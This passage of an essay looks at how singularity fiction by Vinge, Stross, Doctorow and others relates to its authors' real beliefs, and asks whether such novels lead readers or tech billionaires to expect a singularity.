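| Work | What the author must believe | What the author has said about reality |
|---|---|---|
| *Marooned in Realtime* | Nothing, though the disappearance must seem possible | Vinge expected a singularity |
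| *A Fire Upon the Deep* | Nothing, since the physics is openly invented | As above |
| *Accelerando* | That each step could lead to the next | Stross thinks a singularity unlikely |
| *The Rapture of the Nerds* | Nothing, though readers must know the claim to get the joke | Stross as above; Doctorow is sceptical of technological salvation |
| "Catching Crumbs from the Table" | That people would still value science they no longer led | Chiang argues that computers won't make themselves smarter |
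| The Mundane manifesto | That the devices it bans are improbable | Its signatories said so in the manifesto |

Only the refusal rests on a belief about what the real future will contain, and that belief is negative. Even then, someone who expects alien visitors could follow the rules as an exercise. According to io9, Walton said something similar about Vinge, who had written excellent fiction within his constraint the way people write sonnets. She added that "a sonnet is not the only poem you would want to write."

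### Whether stories spread the belief they only suppose

An author who only supposes a singularity may still leave readers expecting one. In an essay that Doctorow answered in Boing Boing's *The Singularity won't be heaven*, the journalist and novelist Annalee Newitz complained that singularity enthusiasts' predictions are not weird enough, because the enthusiasts imagine technology solving old problems and forget that it creates new ones. Many reformers around 1800 expected machines to abolish hard labour. Some decades later, Friedrich Engels walked through Manchester and found that pollution and factory cities had wrecked the workers' lives.

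Doctorow agreed about the forecasters but defended the novelists. He wrote that the singularity in literature is a "straw-man" that lets authors criticize the idea that technology can cure everything, and gave Vinge's *Rainbows End* and his own collaborations with Stross as examples. He is probably right about what these authors intended. But a straw man is a version of a view that no sensible person defends, so readers who know the singularity only from such novels won't have encountered Good's argument or Thorstad's objections to it. They may also enjoy the gadgets without paying attention to the criticism.

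In his 2023 Scientific American essay *Tech Billionaires Need to Stop Trying to Make the Science Fiction*, Stross argued that rich men were trying to build what they had read about as teenagers. Elon Musk wants to colonize Mars, Jeff Bezos prefers giant habitats in orbit, and Mark Zuckerberg had spent $10 billion on the Metaverse, an idea from Neal Stephenson's novel *Snow Crash*. Stross wrote that in novels like his "any foresight is strictly coincidental." He thought most science fiction writers recycle earlier writers' work, including its biases, much like a language model trained on the output of older models.

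The essay accuses billionaires of misreading warnings as instructions. It also says the science fiction of their youth celebrated conquest, capitalism and technical fixes. These accusations don't fit together well, because if the second is true, the billionaires read the fiction correctly. Noahpinion's *In defense of science fiction* points out the shift from one to the other, and takes the first more seriously because similar things do happen. Michael Lewis wrote *Liar's Poker* to expose the excesses of 1980s bond traders, and many readers wrote to ask him how to become bond traders.

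Stross's examples show that these men took names and ambitions from fiction, but not how much the fiction changed what they did. Facebook had owned a maker of virtual reality headsets since 2014, so Zuckerberg had a commercial reason to want a virtual world whatever he had read. Stross points out that Musk lands rockets on barges named after spaceships in Iain M. Banks's novels about a socialist utopia. Musk has not become a socialist, so he seems to have taken what suited him from the novels. Stross lists singularitarianism among the beliefs that circulate in the industry, but none of his examples directly concerns belief in a singularity.

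In a discussion with Stross published in Nautilus, one participant compared people who take science fiction literally to someone who sets out to find Plato's cave. The comparison fits Robinson's machine, which stands for science, better than it fits *Accelerando*. Stross developed his lobsters from an actual experiment, so a reader who asks whether the same thing could happen to people isn't taking an allegory literally.

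Grba (2025) argues more broadly in *Insidious Imaginaries* that science fiction has inspired generations of engineers and scientists, to the point where some universities use it to teach AI. He thinks it also limits them, because it can make certain concepts attractive whether or not they are valid, and crowd out alternatives. In his view, readers can use stories for thought experiments but not for assessing real technology, because authors write them as popular drama. This is plausible, but Grba surveys other people's criticism and doesn't measure anybody's beliefs before and after reading. He also says that ideas flow in both directions, which makes the influence of fiction hard to isolate.

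Surveys of fans wouldn't show whether fiction makes readers more likely to expect a singularity. If 60 per cent of people who expect one had read *Accelerando* and only 5 per cent of other people had, the novel might have convinced them, or they might have read it because they already expected a singularity. Researchers would have to assign people at random to read either *Accelerando* or some other novel, then ask both groups several months later how probable a singularity is. John Carroll's experiment on imagining an election result suggests they would find some effect, but a novel also shows readers difficulties that a brief exercise leaves out.

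Even a good experiment could miss the effect that worries Stross. If a book changed the opinion of only one reader in 10,000, the average opinion would hardly move, but that reader might be someone rich enough to act on the book's ideas, such as the owner of a rocket company.

Newitz has since lost interest in the singularity as a guide to the future. In a 2022 New Scientist column, which they quote in The Hypothesis' *The singularity is officially over* (2022), Newitz argued that belief in the singularity had helped drive Silicon Valley's investment in AI and virtual reality. They preferred the vision in William Gibson's novel *The Peripheral*, where a series of human-caused disasters wrecks the planet and the rich treat everyone else as playthings. The newsletter went out twelve days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The AI boom that followed made "officially over" look premature, but it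 hardly disproves Newitz's forecast that AI would make a few people very rich.

Writers have become more divided as AI has improved. Pesce (2026), in *Peri-Singular*, a tribute of sorts to Vinge, says that a singularity "appears inevitable" and that we are already in its midst, though he expects a long run-up. Doctorow took nearly the opposite view in Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (June 2026), arguing that the dominance of AI is not inevitable. In a Hacker News discussion that May, *Accelerando (2005)* (eamag, 2026), one reader called the novel's "prophecies" scary because they were coming true. The reader pointed to its first hero, who sends out software agents through his glasses to do his research and is helpless once he loses the glasses.

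That is one anonymous comment, but it illustrates how a novel can spread belief without its author encouraging it. The glasses are a good guess about assistants, but they are not evidence for the later chapters, in which machines dismantle planets, because a machine can book a hotel without being able to redesign itself. A reader who counts each correctly predicted gadget as support for the whole plot makes the same mistake as a client who believes the end of a scenario because the first year went as described.

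Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) published a story in *Import AI 458* in which he tries to imagine a good singularity. His company could profit from the future he invents and might help to bring it about. He labelled the story as fiction and printed it alongside a lecture in which he speaks for himself, so readers can compare what he imagines with what he claims.

Novelists can also say in a page whether they believe in the singularity. Vinge said in the afterword to *Marooned in Realtime* that he did, and Walton, who had just enjoyed the book, learned exactly where she disagreed with him. Stross published his best-known disavowal six years after *Accelerando* came out, and by then many readers had written to him as a fellow believer.
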